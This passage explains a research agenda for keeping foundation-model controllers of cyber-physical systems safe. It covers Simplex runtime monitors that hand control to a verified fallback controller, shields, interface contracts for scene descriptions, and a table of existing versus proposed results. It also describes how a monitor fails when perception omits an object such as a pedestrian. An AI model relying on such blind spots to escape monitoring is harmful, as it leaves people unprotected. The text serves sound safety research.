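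*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes leaving the model unverified and limiting what it can do. The proposal relies on an older design called Simplex, in which the model controls the machine as long as a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. If they stop holding, a simpler, verified controller takes over and, for example, brakes or hovers. A shield can also block a single unsafe action without a full handover.

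The assume-guarantee argument has two premises. The monitor hands over control before it is too late, and the simple controller keeps the machine safe starting from any state in which it may receive control. Together they imply that the machine is safe whatever the model commands. AJPF checked an agent against arbitrary percepts, whereas here the rest of the machine has to withstand arbitrary commands. However, the proof no longer covers the model's reasons. It doesn't establish that the model never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, or that it ever does anything useful.

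The agenda also proposes placing an explicit description of the scene, with its objects, positions and relations, between the model and everything that depends on it. A contract for this interface would state units, coordinates, the age of the information, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. The perception component would have to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This would bring back something like percepts, but with probabilities attached.

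The agenda cites results for several of these elements but reports no experiment on the complete arrangement:

| Element | Existing results | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a learned controller | Safety proofs for neural controllers combined with a model of the machine, including emergency braking | Proofs about general-purpose foundation models |
| Handover to a simple controller | Methods that calculate, during operation, which states the machine could reach next | Handover based on all the evidence from design, testing and proof |
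| Contracts for perception | Error bounds estimated from data | A theory for combining such bounds across a whole system |
| Drafting specifications | A tool that turns written traffic rules into driving tests | Specifications that stay traceable from the original rule to the running monitor |

In the last row, the foundation model helps the engineers instead of controlling the machine. It generates a candidate assumption, contract or monitor, which an independent tool such as a model checker accepts or rejects. This could make assumptions much easier to write down, but a checker can confirm only that a formula has the stated consequences. A formula can be valid and still misrepresent the requirement, as the researchers acknowledge. Several of the hand-written formulas in the earlier cases had this fault.

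The scene description is the weakest point of the proposal, because the monitor works from it too. If the perception component leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor finds every safety condition satisfied and the verified controller never takes over. The researchers count this gap between the description and the physical world among four main open problems. They expect to need tests wherever nobody can prove the description is correct.
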